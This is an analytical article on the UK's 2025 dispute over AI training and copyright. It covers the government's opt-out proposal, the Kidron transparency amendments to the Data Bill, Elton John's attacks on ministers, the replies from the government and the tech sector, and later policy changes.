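# How the UK government and the tech sector answered Elton John on AI and copyright

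## What Elton John attacked: the opt-out proposal and the Data Bill

Developers train generative AI models, which produce text, pictures and music, on enormous amounts of copied material, much of it in copyright. In 2024 and 2025 the UK's Labour government, under Keir Starmer, tried to settle when developers need permission to copy this material. Musicians, authors and publishers campaigned against its preferred answer, and the singer Elton John was among the most famous of them. In an interview broadcast by the BBC on 18 May 2025, he called the government "absolute losers" and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, "a bit of a moron".

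John was angry about two things, which much of the coverage treated as one. The first was a proposal to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. The government had consulted on it but had not put it into any bill. The second was the government's refusal to accept an amendment to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, or Data Bill, that would have required AI companies to tell copyright owners which works they had used. Whether a reply to John is a good one often depends on which of the two he meant.

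### The consultation

The UK government proposed the opt-out in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a consultation paper open for comment from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. Ministers described the law on AI training as disputed, though their own summary of it is fairly clear: anyone who copies works to train a model needs a licence from the owners unless an exception applies. An exception allows a particular use, such as quotation, without permission. The UK has an exception for text and data mining, which means copying works so that a computer can analyse them, but it covers only non-commercial research. Some developers argue that existing exceptions protect them, or that UK law doesn't apply because they train in other countries. Copyright owners reject both arguments, and the courts had not settled the dispute by late 2024.

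The government laid out four options. It could leave the law alone (option 0). It could require a licence in every case, even from firms that train abroad and sell in the UK (option 1), though it feared this would drive AI development elsewhere. It could create a broad exception with few or no restrictions (option 2), which would leave owners without control or pay. It preferred option 3, a new text and data mining exception for any purpose, including commercial training, which would let developers train on a work unless its owner had opted out by reserving the rights in advance.

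Under Option 3, developers would need lawful access to a work, which would include anything openly available on the web, and owners would reserve their rights in a machine-readable form. The government also promised not to introduce the exception unless developers became more open about what they train on. The EU has a similar exception in its 2019 copyright directive. The official term was "rights reservation", and Chris Bryant, the minister who took the Data Bill through the Commons, told MPs that he had been keen to avoid the word "opt-out", according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]*. Under either name, developers could train on work they had lawful access to unless its owner had reserved her rights.

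The consultation drew more than 11,500 responses, and the government has since moved away from what the law firm Osborne Clarke calls its initial preference.

### The Data Bill and the Kidron amendments

The Data Bill covered data-sharing schemes, digital identity checks, a register of underground pipes and cables, and sexually explicit deepfakes. The government put no copyright reform in it. During its passage, ministers added duties to publish reports and an economic impact assessment on AI and copyright, but these did not change anyone's rights.

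The enforceable provisions came from the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits there as a crossbencher (a member of no party), moved a series of amendments. Peers passed the first package in January 2025 by 145 votes to 126, as Press Gazette's *Lords amendments offer AI copyright protection for publishers* (2025) records. According to HSF Kramer's *Data (Use and Access) Bill amendments could require transparency from webcrawlers* (2025), firms with a significant number of UK users would have had to comply with UK copyright law wherever they trained their models. They would also have had to name their crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), disclose their training material and update that information every month. The Information Commissioner would have enforced all these requirements. The government used its Commons majority to remove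 the package.

In May, Kidron proposed a narrower amendment, 49B, which dealt only with disclosure. Its text, in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, would have required ministers to make regulations under which AI companies serving the UK published information about their training data, named their bots, and gave each copyright owner an effective way to identify every individual work of theirs that the companies had used. Ministers would have had 12 months to put draft regulations before Parliament. The amendment dropped the duty to obey UK copyright law wherever training took place. Complete Music Update's *House Of Lords puts transparency obligation for AI companies* (2025) describes the cut as a compromise that won over the Conservative front bench, which had abstained on the earlier version.

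On 12 May peers passed amendment 49B by 272 votes to 125. Two days later MPs rejected it by 297 to 168, as Besley reported for the Press Association in *Elton John slams government as 'losers' over AI copyright row*. The only formal reason the Commons gave was that the amendment would involve charges on public funds. Both Houses must ordinarily agree on a bill's wording before it can become law, and the stage at which they pass it back and forth is called ping-pong. It ended on 11 June, after several more rounds, with no transparency requirement in the Bill, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK Data (Use and Access) Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (2025).

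Some news reports misdescribed 49B. An AFP report, Fortune's *British government under fire from hundreds of artists including Dua Lipa* (2025), states that under 49B authors must give permission for the use of their work. It also wrongly places the proposed copyright exception inside the Data Bill. Other reports described permission as the amendment's aim. Besley called it "designed to ensure" that copyright holders would have to give permission, and the BBC's *Elton John brands government 'absolute losers' over AI copyright plans* says the transparency requirements "aim to ensure" the same thing. This wording is defensible as an account of what the campaigners hoped for, but it is misleading about the amendment's legal effect, because 49B contained no rule about permission.

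Kidron told peers in the Lords debate, which Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* reproduces, that the amendment "would not change copyright". In her view the law already required permission, but owners could not enforce it because they could not see who had copied what. In the Commons vote of 14 May, MPs left the permission rule as it was and rejected a means of finding out who had broken it. The vote can be mistaken for one to let AI companies take work without asking, perhaps because the January package did have a clause on compliance with copyright law.

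### One songwriter, three sets of rules

A songwriter might record her own songs, own all the rights, and post the recordings and lyrics on her website. A company might then copy them to train a commercial music model.

Under existing law, an AI company that copies a songwriter's work in the UK to train a model needs a licence, unless one of the disputed exceptions applies. The songwriter can refuse, set a price, or sue if the company copied her songs without permission. But developers disclose little about their training data, so she will probably never learn that her songs were in it. If the company did the copying in another country, UK copyright law does not apply to the training.

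Because she has put her songs on the open web, the opt-out lets the company copy them without asking or paying, unless she has attached a reservation that its software can read. If she has, the company needs a licence, as before, and copying without one infringes her copyright. Her protection therefore depends on how well the reservation works, and the UK government openly acknowledged weaknesses. The most common tool is robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers should leave alone. It works at the level of the site, so she could not use it to hold back one song and release another, or to block generative AI with any precision while allowing search engines. It also doesn't cover copies elsewhere. A fan might post her lyrics on another site with no reservation attached, and the government asked respondents whether companies could use such copies, without answering the question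 itself. If she had signed her rights over to a publisher or a label, the decision to opt out would have been theirs.

A transparency requirement like 49B would have given her information without changing her rights. She could have looked up which of her songs the company had used, then asked for a licence fee or gone to a lawyer, though 49B would not have paid her legal bills. The duty would have applied to any AI service with a significant number of UK users, including those whose makers train abroad. But if she discovered that the copying took place in California, she would still have no claim under UK law for the training, because the clause that would have given her one was lost with the January package.

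The government wanted transparency together with the exception, so the two measures were never strict alternatives. Complete Music Update reports that the music industry wanted transparency straight away and opposed the exception altogether.

### John's charges, January to June 2025

John first intervened in January 2025, while the consultation was open, with a statement to *The Sunday Times* about musicians' earnings. The Journal's *Elton John and Paul McCartney warn UK government's AI plan would 'threaten'* quotes him as saying that the change would give big technology companies "free and easy access" to artists' work, that they would use it to make competing music, and that this would "dilute and threaten young artists' earnings even further". This is a forecast, and a minister could answer it by showing that new artists can easily reserve their rights, or that licence fees would make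 up for what they lost. Access would be free only for work whose owners had not opted out, and John was presumably worried that newcomers would fail to do so. In the debate of 12 May, a composer in the Lords offered a partial precedent when he told peers that streaming had cut the royalties even of stars like John, and that little-known songwriters now make "a pittance". His example is a reason to worry about how new technology affects musicians' pay, but it isn't evidence about AI training.

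On 10 May, two days before the Lords vote, more than 400 artists and business leaders, including John, published an open letter to Starmer. In the extracts in Record of the Day's *Creative titans and industry leaders urge the Prime Minister*, the signatories wrote that Britain would lose "an immense growth opportunity" if it gave creative work away to a few overseas technology companies, and that Kidron's amendments would "spur a dynamic licensing market". The reasoning behind the second claim is that a company that has to disclose what it copied runs a serious risk of being sued, and will prefer to buy a licence. This is disputable, since companies might simply avoid British work instead. The signatories asked for the transparency amendment, although AFP described the letter as a call to scrap the government's plans.

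In a BBC interview on 18 May, four days after MPs had rejected 49B, John said ministers would be "committing theft, thievery on a high scale" if they let AI companies use artists' work without paying. As a legal claim this is easy to answer, because if Parliament creates an exception, copying within its terms is legal. It is harder to dismiss the moral complaint that the state would be handing over people's property without their agreement, and any answer depends on ordinary artists really being able to use the opt-out. Young artists, John said, "haven't got the resources to keep checking or fight big tech", in the fuller version of the quotation that Holton gives in *'Criminal': Elton John condemns UK's AI copyright plans*. This objection seems to merit more attention than the insults got. A transparency requirement would have made checking easier, but neither the opt-out nor 49B would have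 done much about the legal costs of fighting.

John, a Labour supporter, also said he felt "incredibly betrayed". As evidence, he said that the Lords had voted "more than two to one in our favour" and the government had dismissed the vote. He was right about the margin, but peers had voted on transparency. Neither House had voted on the opt-out proposal, which was the theft he had described a moment earlier. His complaint that ministers had ignored the Lords was therefore about the Data Bill, and they could not answer it by saying that the consultation was still undecided.

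John said he was ready to take ministers to court and "fight it all the way" if the government did not change its plans. At that point, neither the law nor any bill contained an exception for a court to consider. His personal remarks, that Starmer needed to "wise up" and that Kyle was "a bit of a moron", were opinions that nobody could rebut. His underlying accusation, that the government was about to "rob young people of their legacy and their income", repeated the January forecast in angrier words.

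By 4 June his tone was milder. He accepted an award from the American music magazine *Billboard* on the evening that the Lords defeated the government over the Bill for a fifth time. RTÉ's *Elton John says 'we will not back down' in awards speech* reports that he said the campaigners were "not anti AI", nor against big technology companies or Labour. He still called the issue "existential" and asked for the principles of transparency and the artist's full permission to be included in the Data Bill "as a backstop". The demand for permission went further than the disclosure rule that peers had passed in May. The law already required permission, as a minister could have replied, but John's word "backstop" suggests that he wanted the requirement written into the Bill before ministers could bring in an opt-out.

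## How ministers replied, and what they conceded

Ministers' early replies to John were short and friendly. When a BBC interviewer asked Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, about the plans on 26 January 2025, she said "we want to support artists" (Philstar, 2025). Her remark did not address artists' objection that the opt-out would cost them money.

Journalists put John's and Paul McCartney's worries to Keir Starmer in late February, during a trip to Washington. He said that the creative sector and AI were both "really important to our economy", that the government would review the consultation responses, and that he wanted "creatives to thrive", according to Maddox, in *Starmer pledges to review AI plans after musicians and artists warn*. The consultation had just closed, and any government would have reviewed the responses. Starmer did not say whether he still favoured the opt-out, or what he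 would do if artists and AI companies wanted incompatible things.

After John's interview of 18 May, a government spokesperson told the BBC that "no changes" to copyright law would be "considered unless we are completely satisfied they work for creators", as quoted in Music Week's *Elton John calls government 'absolute losers' over AI proposals*. Taken literally, that comes close to giving creators a veto, although ministers would decide when they were satisfied. The technology department set a different test. Its spokesperson, quoted in The Independent's *Sir Elton John ‘incredibly betrayed’ by Government’s path on copyright law* (2025), promised not to legislate until there was a practical plan that "delivers on each of our objectives". One of those objectives, in the consultation paper, was wide access to material for AI developers, so a plan that worked for creators but not for developers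 would fail this test.

The government did not explain in either statement why AI companies should not have to disclose their training data in the meantime, as the Lords had voted to require. The promise to the BBC was about changes to copyright law, which Kidron's amendment did not make. The government's other offer was a report and an economic impact assessment, according to GB News' *Sir Elton John, 78, fumes Starmer needs to 'wise up'*.

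By then the government had begun to back away from the opt-out. *Ministers reconsider changes to copyright law after backlash* (Courea and Milmo, 2025) quoted a source close to Kyle on 5 May as saying the opt-out was no longer his preferred option, only one of several. John's insults came two weeks later, so they can't have caused the retreat, though they may have led Kyle to admit it publicly sooner.

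### Kyle's speech of 22 May and his June interview

Kyle asked MPs to reject 49D, Kidron's next version of the transparency amendment, four days after John called him "a bit of a moron". Peers had just passed it by 289 votes to 118. According to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), the official record of the debate, he began by thanking "national treasures" such as Ian McKellen, Kate Bush "and, yes, Sir Elton John", all of whom he had seen perform live. He did not mention the insult. Later he said that the debate had never needed "the language of conflict, betrayal or slavery" (John had used the word "betrayed") and that it was "time to tone down the unnecessary rhetoric".

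Kyle also regretted that the consultation and the Bill had "collided", though he called this inevitable because versions of the Bill had been before Parliament since the previous government. He could, however, have delayed the consultation until the Bill had passed. His second regret was that by indicating a preferred option he had "appeared to some" to take a side before everyone felt heard. When a Labour MP asked him to confirm "once and for all" that the government had abandoned the opt-out, Kyle replied that he had believed it could bring the two sides together, "but I now accept that that is not the case".

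This was a real concession, which Kyle had not made on the record before. But he had not said yes to the question. He had given up on the opt-out as a compromise without ruling it out as a policy. On 2 June Maggie Jones, the minister who handled the Bill in the Lords, still told peers that the government had "an open mind" about the outcome of the consultation.

Kyle went a little further on the BBC on 8 June. According to LBC's *Minister says AI ‘does lie’ but defends Government amid copyright row* (2025), he said that he had "mistakenly" called the opt-out his preferred option, which gave it more prominence than some creatives wanted, and that he had "sort of gone back to the drawing board". This makes the preference sound like a slip in presentation, but the UK government had promised in the consultation paper to use the responses "to shape how we implement our proposed approach", which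 suggests that ministers were asking more about how to bring in the opt-out than whether to. The government formally dropped its preference on 18 March 2026, when Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, said that it "no longer has a preferred option". Only 3% of respondents had backed the opt-out, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026).

### Was the law certain?

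During the speech, Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative who chaired the Commons culture committee, complained that ministers kept repeating a "mantra" about uncertainty in copyright law. She thought the law clearly prohibited training a commercial model in the UK on copyrighted work without permission. Kyle answered that he had "not used the word 'uncertainty'" or implied that uncertainty was the problem. He called existing law "very certain" but "not fit for purpose".

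John Whittingdale, a Conservative former culture secretary, pointed out that the ministerial foreword to the consultation suggested otherwise. The foreword does describe the application of copyright law to AI training as "disputed", and it says "this legal uncertainty" is holding back investment. Kyle had also used the word himself, so his denial is accurate only if he meant that afternoon's speech. In the press release that launched the consultation, the UK government's *UK consults on proposals to give creative industries and AI developers clarity*, he presented the package as a way "to address uncertainty about how copyright law applies to AI".

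Bryant interrupted Whittingdale to say that he had said in several debates that the law was not uncertain. On 3 June he said the government's position was that copyright law is clear. The next day Jones told peers that the law in this area was "complex and disputed", according to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*.

These statements can be reconciled, because the basic rule about licences is clear, while people dispute whether an exception covers a particular developer and where the copying took place. No minister put it quite like that to MPs. The wording mattered because uncertainty in the law gives Parliament a reason to rewrite it, but if the law is certain and companies are ignoring it, the obvious remedy is enforcement, and owners can't enforce their rights without information. Kyle gave up the main reason his department had offered for reform when he called the law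 certain, and Kidron told peers on 2 June that any suggestion of uncertainty was now "discredited".

### "Not a single word of copyright law"

Ministers most often replied that the Bill left copyright alone. Bryant told MPs on 3 June that if it passed as the government wanted, "not a single word of copyright law will have changed". Jones had made the same point on 19 May, the day after John's interview, in closing a Lords debate where peers accused the government of stripping away artists' rights. In that speech, recorded in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, she said the government had proposed no legislation on copyright and that works remained protected unless an existing exception applied or the owner gave permission.

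This was correct, though Kyle overstated it on 22 May when he claimed that the Bill "does not mention AI or copyright". The Bill did contain the government's own reporting duties, but his error doesn't weaken the argument.

Kidron accepted that the law was unchanged and told Jones that this was "precisely the problem", because "what you cannot see you cannot enforce". Bryant gave her some support on 10 June, perhaps without meaning to. He reminded MPs that the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 leaves owners to take action over infringement, and that governments do not normally enforce the law. To do that, owners need to know what a company has copied. Bryant had already told MPs on 14 May that if there were a simple way to enforce these rights today, "I would seize it".

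The argument refutes the charge that the Bill would make it legal to take artists' work, but it does not answer the complaint about enforcement. It also failed to reassure many people who knew it was true. Jim Knight, a Labour peer who thought the Bill did creators no active harm, said on 19 May that the creative sector's trust had collapsed because the consultation "preferred the wrong option", and that it no longer believed ministers' reassurances.

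### One comprehensive law

Ministers also argued that Parliament should deal with AI and copyright "in the round" and not "piecemeal". Jones said on 19 May that licensing depends on transparency and artists' pay depends on licensing, so the government wanted to design the rules together. She said regulating one part early would "hamstring us" on the others. But if everything else depends on transparency, that seems a reason to begin with it, and she gave no example of a licensing rule or technical standard that early disclosure would have prevented.

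Bryant raised a more specific objection, asking what would happen if Parliament required disclosure and the companies refused. Ministers might need to create a new offence, and he thought it wrong to do that through regulations, which MPs can only accept or reject whole. Without enforcement, he said, a transparency rule would not make "the blindest bit of difference".

The criticism that 49D lacked enforcement powers was fair, but the government had helped to create that gap. It had removed Kidron's January package, which made the Information Commissioner responsible for enforcement. MPs then rejected 49B on grounds of cost, and Bryant explained that any enforcement system was likely to need public money. Kidron therefore left enforcement to ministers' discretion in 49D, and Jones said she was pleased with the change. Three days later Kyle told MPs that one of the faults of 49D was that it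 "does not include powers of enforcement". Each objection was reasonable by itself, but it is hard to see how Kidron could have drafted an amendment that met them all.

Critics mainly feared delay. Whittingdale expected the government's process to take "another few years", while companies went on ignoring robots.txt. Julian Smith, another Conservative, pointed out on 3 June that the government had no copyright bill in its programme, and predicted that the ministers would be promoted before one appeared. When an MP asked for a timetable, Bryant said only "as soon as possible". Jones fairly replied that Kidron's rules would themselves take 18 months to come into effect, so neither side was offering a quick remedy. The government agreed to publish its report and impact assessment within nine months instead of 12, to update Parliament after six, and to cover enforcement and models trained overseas.

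Events have favoured the critics on timing. Kyle promised legislation "in the most rapid fashion possible". But in March 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the government said it would gather more evidence and would not reform copyright law until it was confident of meeting its objectives. 49D would have brought in transparency rules around the end of 2026, by Jones's estimate of 18 months.

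Ministers never gave a convincing reason for refusing a middle course, a backstop power that would let them impose transparency by regulation later if voluntary measures failed. The Labour MP Polly Billington asked them to take this power, citing the Digital Economy Act 2010, in which an earlier Labour government had taken a similar one against music piracy. Kyle replied that his successors might use such a power in very different ways and create instability. Bryant said that most of the 2010 Act never came into force. When the Conservative peer Michael Forsyth raised the question again on 11 June, Jones told him that the government's existing powers were sufficient. Five days later she wrote in *Letter from Baroness Jones to Lord Forsyth* (2025) that her words may have suggested that a specific power already existed in statute.

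### Training in other countries

Kyle told MPs that much creative content "has already been scraped elsewhere in the world", and that they should not kid themselves that the UK can exercise "extraterritorial reach that we simply do not have". He was right about copyright infringement, because UK copyright law does not cover copying done abroad.

Kidron's amendment, in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), attached the duty to any trader offering an AI service with "links with the United Kingdom", wherever the copying took place. A country can set conditions for companies that sell to its residents, whatever they did before entering its market. Option 1 in the government's consultation would have set such conditions, but ministers resisted it because they feared driving developers away. Kyle would have had a stronger case if he had argued from that economic cost. He could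 also have said that British regulators would struggle to check what a foreign company disclosed.

His own answer was a law that would encourage AI companies to invest in Britain and so "come and obey the law of this land". The opt-out had been meant to attract those companies by giving developers easier access to material. He had accepted that the opt-out would not bring the two sides together, but he did not say what would attract the companies instead.

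### Fairness between the two sectors

Near the end of his speech, Kyle said "This House is not putting the interests of one sector above those of another", and he regretted that people had portrayed the issue as a choice between creatives and AI. Kidron attacked this on 2 June, calling it "extraordinary" that ministers should think it unfair "to the sector doing the stealing" to enforce the law (Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025)).

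Her objection assumes that the companies were breaking UK law, which Kyle had not admitted. He had said that AI models had already absorbed much content, "usually from other territories and under the current law", and she presented this as an admission of theft. But she was right that even-handedness makes little sense where a company did copy works in Britain without a licence or an exception. A government can weigh two industries' interests when it writes a new law, but it has no similar reason to balance a copyright owner against someone who has already infringed the owner's rights.

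Six weeks later Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, made a promise that was hard to reconcile with Kyle's neutrality. She told a music-industry party on 14 July that if a change to copyright did not work for the creative industries, "we will not do it", according to UK Music's *Culture Secretary Says Government Will Not Press Ahead With Copyright Law Shake-up* (2025). She also said that she and Kyle spoke "with one voice". Her promise was the plainest answer any minister gave to John's fear of the opt-out, and she did not offer AI companies the same assurance, at least in that speech. But ministers could keep the promise by leaving the law unchanged, which would not help artists find out who had used their work.

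### What John got wrong, and what ministers left unanswered

Ministers were entitled to correct John on two points. He had called the government's conduct "a criminal offence, I think", but proposing a change in the law is not a crime. He was also wrong to treat the defeat of Kidron's amendment as part of the same theft, since nothing in the Bill let anyone take his songs. But the opt-out he was attacking was still the government's published preference when he spoke on 18 May, and only an anonymous source had indicated otherwise.

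Some of John's allies disliked the insults. Tom Watson, a former deputy leader of the Labour Party who chaired the trade body UK Music, told peers on 19 May that John "was wrong yesterday to personalise this debate". Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025) shows that he then defended John's right to a hearing, asking what the singer had to do "to make you hear him", and voted against his own front bench because ministers had offered "no credible alternative". Watson spoke for an interested party, but he distinguished John's tone from his argument more clearly than ministers did. Jones repeated Kyle's appeal on 2 June and asked peers to avoid "the language of betrayal and conflict". Forsyth replied that a minister who complains about tone has lost the argument. That doesn't follow, although the appeal did not answer the charge.

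John's most practical complaint was that young artists lack the resources to keep checking on technology companies or fight them. Kyle spoke of creatives "large and small" and promised them more "grip" in the digital age, but did not say who would pay when an unknown songwriter had to sue. Jones came closest to an answer in her closing speech of 19 May. She said the government was "sympathetic" to the argument that individuals find it harder than large agencies to enforce their rights in court, and that the planned working groups would look into it.

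## How the tech sector and commentators defended the opt-out

Few people outside government defended the opt-out as ministers had designed it. Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister, thought it was a fair compromise, and the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, agreed with reservations. OpenAI, Google and the lobby group for British start-ups found it too restrictive and wanted a broad copyright exception that owners could not opt out of. Others mainly criticised the artists' campaign, saying it exaggerated the harm from AI or pushed copyright into the wrong bill. Almost all of them were responding to the campaign in general rather than to John, and the industry had made much of its case before his interview on 18 May 2025.

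### Companies that wanted more than an opt-out

Two Commons committees held a joint hearing on AI and copyright on 4 February 2025. They invited Google and OpenAI, which declined because the consultation was still open. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition, which has about 4,000 start-ups in its network, appeared and asked for option 2, the exception with no opt-out. In UK Parliament's *Oral evidence* (2025), Ali argued that founders compare countries before deciding where to base their companies, and that the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel all give developers more freedom. Ali also argued that opt-out tools had no common standard, so start-ups would struggle with costs that the largest companies could absorb, and would have to keep checking whether copyright owners had changed their minds.

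Ali said less about artists' pay. When an MP asked how British creatives would protect their incomes under option 2, he replied that America's creative industry and tech sector were both thriving. Caroline Dinenage pointed out that American courts had not settled whether "fair use", the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission, covers AI training. If the law there is still in dispute, the success of America's creative industry is little evidence of what a broad exception would do.

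James Smith, who ran a marketplace for licensed training data called Human Native AI, gave MPs a different picture, although his company belonged to the same coalition. He said that AI models had already consumed most of the open web, and that some of the world's best labs were coming to him for legitimate access to more. The committee chair, Chi Onwurah, then asked whether it was technically possible to identify every piece of creative work that goes into a language model. Ali said no, but Smith and Sebastian Posth, whose company makes rights-management software, said yes. Both men had a commercial interest in the matter, but their answers show that the tech sector was divided on whether full transparency was possible.

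*SITC Chair writes to Google, OpenAI on AI, copyright* (Mann, 2025) reported that Onwurah wrote to both companies after the hearing, and in April the committee made their consultation responses public. OpenAI called a broad exception "the most effective way" for the government to achieve its goals, according to Music Business Worldwide's *For Google and OpenAI, the UK's proposed loosening of copyright laws for*. In the passages that the law firm Wiggin quotes, Google said that training on the open web must be free and rejected rights reservation as a licensing mechanism. On that view, owners can perhaps block a crawler, but their refusal does not open the negotiation over price that ministers had hoped for.

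The lobbying also produced some very large economic estimates. Public First's *Why text and data mining matters for Britain’s businesses*, which Microsoft commissioned, modelled four policies. According to the commentator James O'Malley's *Britain seems to have taken the worst possible position on the AI/copyright*, it found that GDP would gain £510 billion under the most permissive rules and £290 billion under heavy restrictions. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, estimated that even the opt-out would cost at least £29.9 billion over five years by sending investment elsewhere. Newspaper publishers paid for a rebuttal of both studies and a third from the tech trade body CCIA. It concluded that none of them showed a broad exception would bring net growth, according to the News Media Association's *Big Tech ‘Fantasy Economics’ Fails To Demonstrate Weakening UK Copyright Law Will*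 (2026). All of these groups had an interest in the answer. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* called the effect of the existing law on the economy "uncertain", which seems about right.

### The Tony Blair Institute's case for a compromise

The most careful defence of the opt-out is the Tony Blair Institute's *Rebooting copyright*, published in April 2025, the month before John's interview. The Institute called the government's proposal "a good starting point". It argued on principle that anyone may read a public web page and profit from what they learn, so a commercial AI model should be free to do the same. As an example, it said nobody expected Tracey Emin to pay Louise Bourgeois after seeing Bourgeois's work at the Tate in 1995.

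The comparison leaves out copying, which copyright controls. Emin looked at the work, while a developer makes copies by downloading files. The Institute concedes that people can sometimes recover individual training items from a finished model, but it thinks developers can deal with this by filtering the model's output.

Its practical argument is better. UK copyright law applies only in the UK, so strict rules would protect British work only if the government also kept out models trained abroad. Such a ban would be hard to enforce and would deprive every other industry of those models. An exception like the EU's would at least give other countries a rule they could copy.

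The Institute also admitted that opt-outs worked badly. A web address shows where a copy of a song is, but not who owns the songwriting, performance and recording rights in it, or which of those owners has refused. An owner who wants to block only AI crawlers has to list them one at a time, and some companies run several. Social-media sites often give users no such control. Months can pass between a crawler listing a page and a developer downloading it, so an opt-out made in the meantime may have no effect.

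The Institute therefore wanted developers to check for refusals every time they trained a model, and to look for a refusal attached to the original work even when they had found a copy elsewhere. It pointed to software from the company Spawning that could do some of this. It also wanted a single international standard and a dedicated scheme for paying creators. This opt-out required much more than robots.txt could deliver in 2025, so a minister who accepted the Institute's whole argument could still have had good reason to wait.

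### Nick Clegg's argument

Clegg also defended the opt-out in late May 2025, while promoting a book at the Charleston Festival in Sussex. Until January 2025, he had been president of global affairs at Meta, which owns Facebook and develops its own AI models. According to IBTimes UK's *Ex-Meta Executive Says Requiring Artist Consent to Train AI Could 'Kill' UK's*, he was answering "quite a lot of voices" who wanted companies to ask before training. He did not name John in the remarks that the press reported.

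Nick Clegg argued that AI systems train on so much data that nobody could ask all the owners first. The Decoder's *Nick Clegg says a mandatory AI training opt-in would kill the UK's* quotes him as saying that a rule requiring this "just collides with the physics of the technology itself". He said that if Britain alone adopted such a rule, it would "basically kill the AI industry in this country overnight". He therefore argued that artists should have a right to opt out, but that companies should not have to ask them first.

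The premise about scale is true of general-purpose models like ChatGPT, but not of every model that matters to musicians. The Tony Blair Institute mentions Beatoven.ai, which built a music generator entirely on licensed material. Music generators are the kind of product that John feared would compete with young artists.

Clegg was also right that a company can't ask everyone. Much of the web consists of things like old blogs, whose owners nobody could trace. But a company can get a great deal of valuable work by asking a few large owners. *Copyright wars 3.0*, by the policy analyst Monica Horten (2025), cites a count of nearly 30 public agreements between publishers and AI companies by the beginning of June 2025. Complete Music Update's *Technology Secretary Liz Kendall ready to reset discussion on AI* (2025) reports that the major record labels were announcing deals too by that November.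 These deals don't prove that anyone could license the whole open web, and they may do little for artists outside the big catalogues. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Reema Selhi told a Lords committee that many rights holders gained nothing from such agreements because AI companies did not think they needed to clear copyright in their work.

The difficulty of finding owners also counts against Clegg's own remedy, the opt-out, because a developer who cannot tell who owns a song will struggle to tell whether the owner has opted out. Under an opt-out, the artist bears the burden of that uncertainty, whereas the developer would bear it if the law required permission.

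His prediction about Britain is the weakest part. The law already required permission for copying done in the UK, and the AI industry had not died. Onward's *Permission to Learn*, a think-tank paper that favours a broad exception, reports that Britain came third in Stanford University's ranking of national AI sectors and had 116 newly funded AI companies in 2024. It also says none of the best-known language models is trained in Britain. The law probably puts companies off training here, and the impact assessment called it "a significant constraint" in a passage O'Malley quotes, but failing to attract training is different from killing the industry overnight.

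A rule that reached models trained abroad might have done sudden damage, and Ali had warned MPs that Kidron's January package would leave companies unable to offer their models in Britain. But by the time Clegg spoke, her amendment would have required disclosure rather than permission. According to IBTimes UK, he accepted that creators deserve transparency, so he could have backed the amendment without retracting what he had said about consent. Disclosure would still have helped owners enforce a permission rule that he thought ruinous, but to oppose the amendment on that ground, he would have had to argue that Parliament should leave the existing law unenforced until it could change it.

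### What an opt-out asks of artists

Clegg thought it "not unreasonable" to expect artists to opt out. But in February 2025, three months before John's interview, Cambridge researchers had urged the government not to create an exception, with or without an opt-out, until it had a robust analysis of the effect on the creative industries (Glenster, Hampton and colleagues, 2025, *AI, Copyright, and Productivity in the Creative Industries*). Their main worry, according to the University of Cambridge's summary, *Forcing UK creatives to ‘opt out’ of AI training risks stifling new* (2025), was that people at the start of their careers lack the skills and resources to meet the legal requirements, and John later made much the same point.

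The Cambridge researchers also asked what would happen after an artist opted out, since it was unclear how anyone would identify her work in a dataset or erase it. They wanted mandatory transparency and standard licences. Ann Kristin Glenster, the lead author, said that "the business case has yet to be made" for an opt-out that would promote growth in the creative industries. The Lords communications committee took a similar view of the burden. In May 2026 its chair, Barbara Keeley, called the opt-out "unworkable" and unfair to individual owners, according to WiredGov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*.

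In *Copyright and AI in the UK opting-in or opting-out?*, the academics Kretschmer, Meletti and colleagues (2025) called the opt-out "a missed opportunity" for a more straightforward innovation policy. They agreed with the Startup Coalition that it would raise costs and keep new companies out of the market, but they did not want a broad exception. They proposed letting companies use works without permission for research before a product goes on sale, and requiring permission otherwise. Developers would have to disclose what they used, and authors and performers would get a share of the licence fees that their publishers and producers negotiate. Neither the opt-out nor the Kidron amendments guaranteed that a musician whose label licenses her recordings would receive much of the money.

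### Complaints about the campaign

Onward attacked the campaign most harshly, in a paper published after the Data Bill passed. It called the demand for licence fees "rent-seeking", an attempt to use the law to extract income from someone else's business. It argued that AI output does not replace the works a model was trained on, and that there is "no credible evidence" of AI undermining human creativity. It cited record numbers of new films, songs and games. This is poor evidence against John's January 2025 complaint that AI music would dilute young artists' earnings, because one would also expect a record number of songs if he was right.

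Onward's argument about money was stronger. AI companies compete fiercely and any single song adds very little to a large model, so an individual artist's fee might be tiny even if every company paid. Onward was less reliable on the law, claiming that Kidron's amendment demanded "the full publication of all URLs and data" that a company had used. Amendment 49B might have required similar records so that owners could find their own works, but not necessarily a public list of everything.

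Few signed pieces answered John by name in May and June 2025, and those few hardly defend the opt-out. Horten came closest to a rebuttal on 1 June. She quoted his "absolute losers" remark and supported Kyle's refusal to accept the Lords' amendments, arguing that copyright policy belongs in copyright law, where people can properly assess its economic and technical effects. She thought the amendments showed signs of haste and risked "a muddled statute". Her point about haste is fair, but the Bill already covered subjects from underground pipes to deepfakes, so it is hard to see why copyright alone was out of place. She did not side with the AI companies either. She expected the real victims to be authors, including academics, who earn little from their work and would lose even the credit for it.

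Oona Lagercrantz, in CEPA's *Crunch time for UK copyright*, blamed John and other celebrities for turning the reforms into "a PR disaster". She thought British law put the country at a disadvantage in AI, but she also quoted an expert who said that copyright owners in the EU, which already has an opt-out, find it almost impossible to learn whether a model was trained on their work. The columnist Stokel-Walker (2025) took John's side in *Labour is making a catastrophic mistake by ignoring Elton John* and warned about the influence of big technology companies on AI policy.

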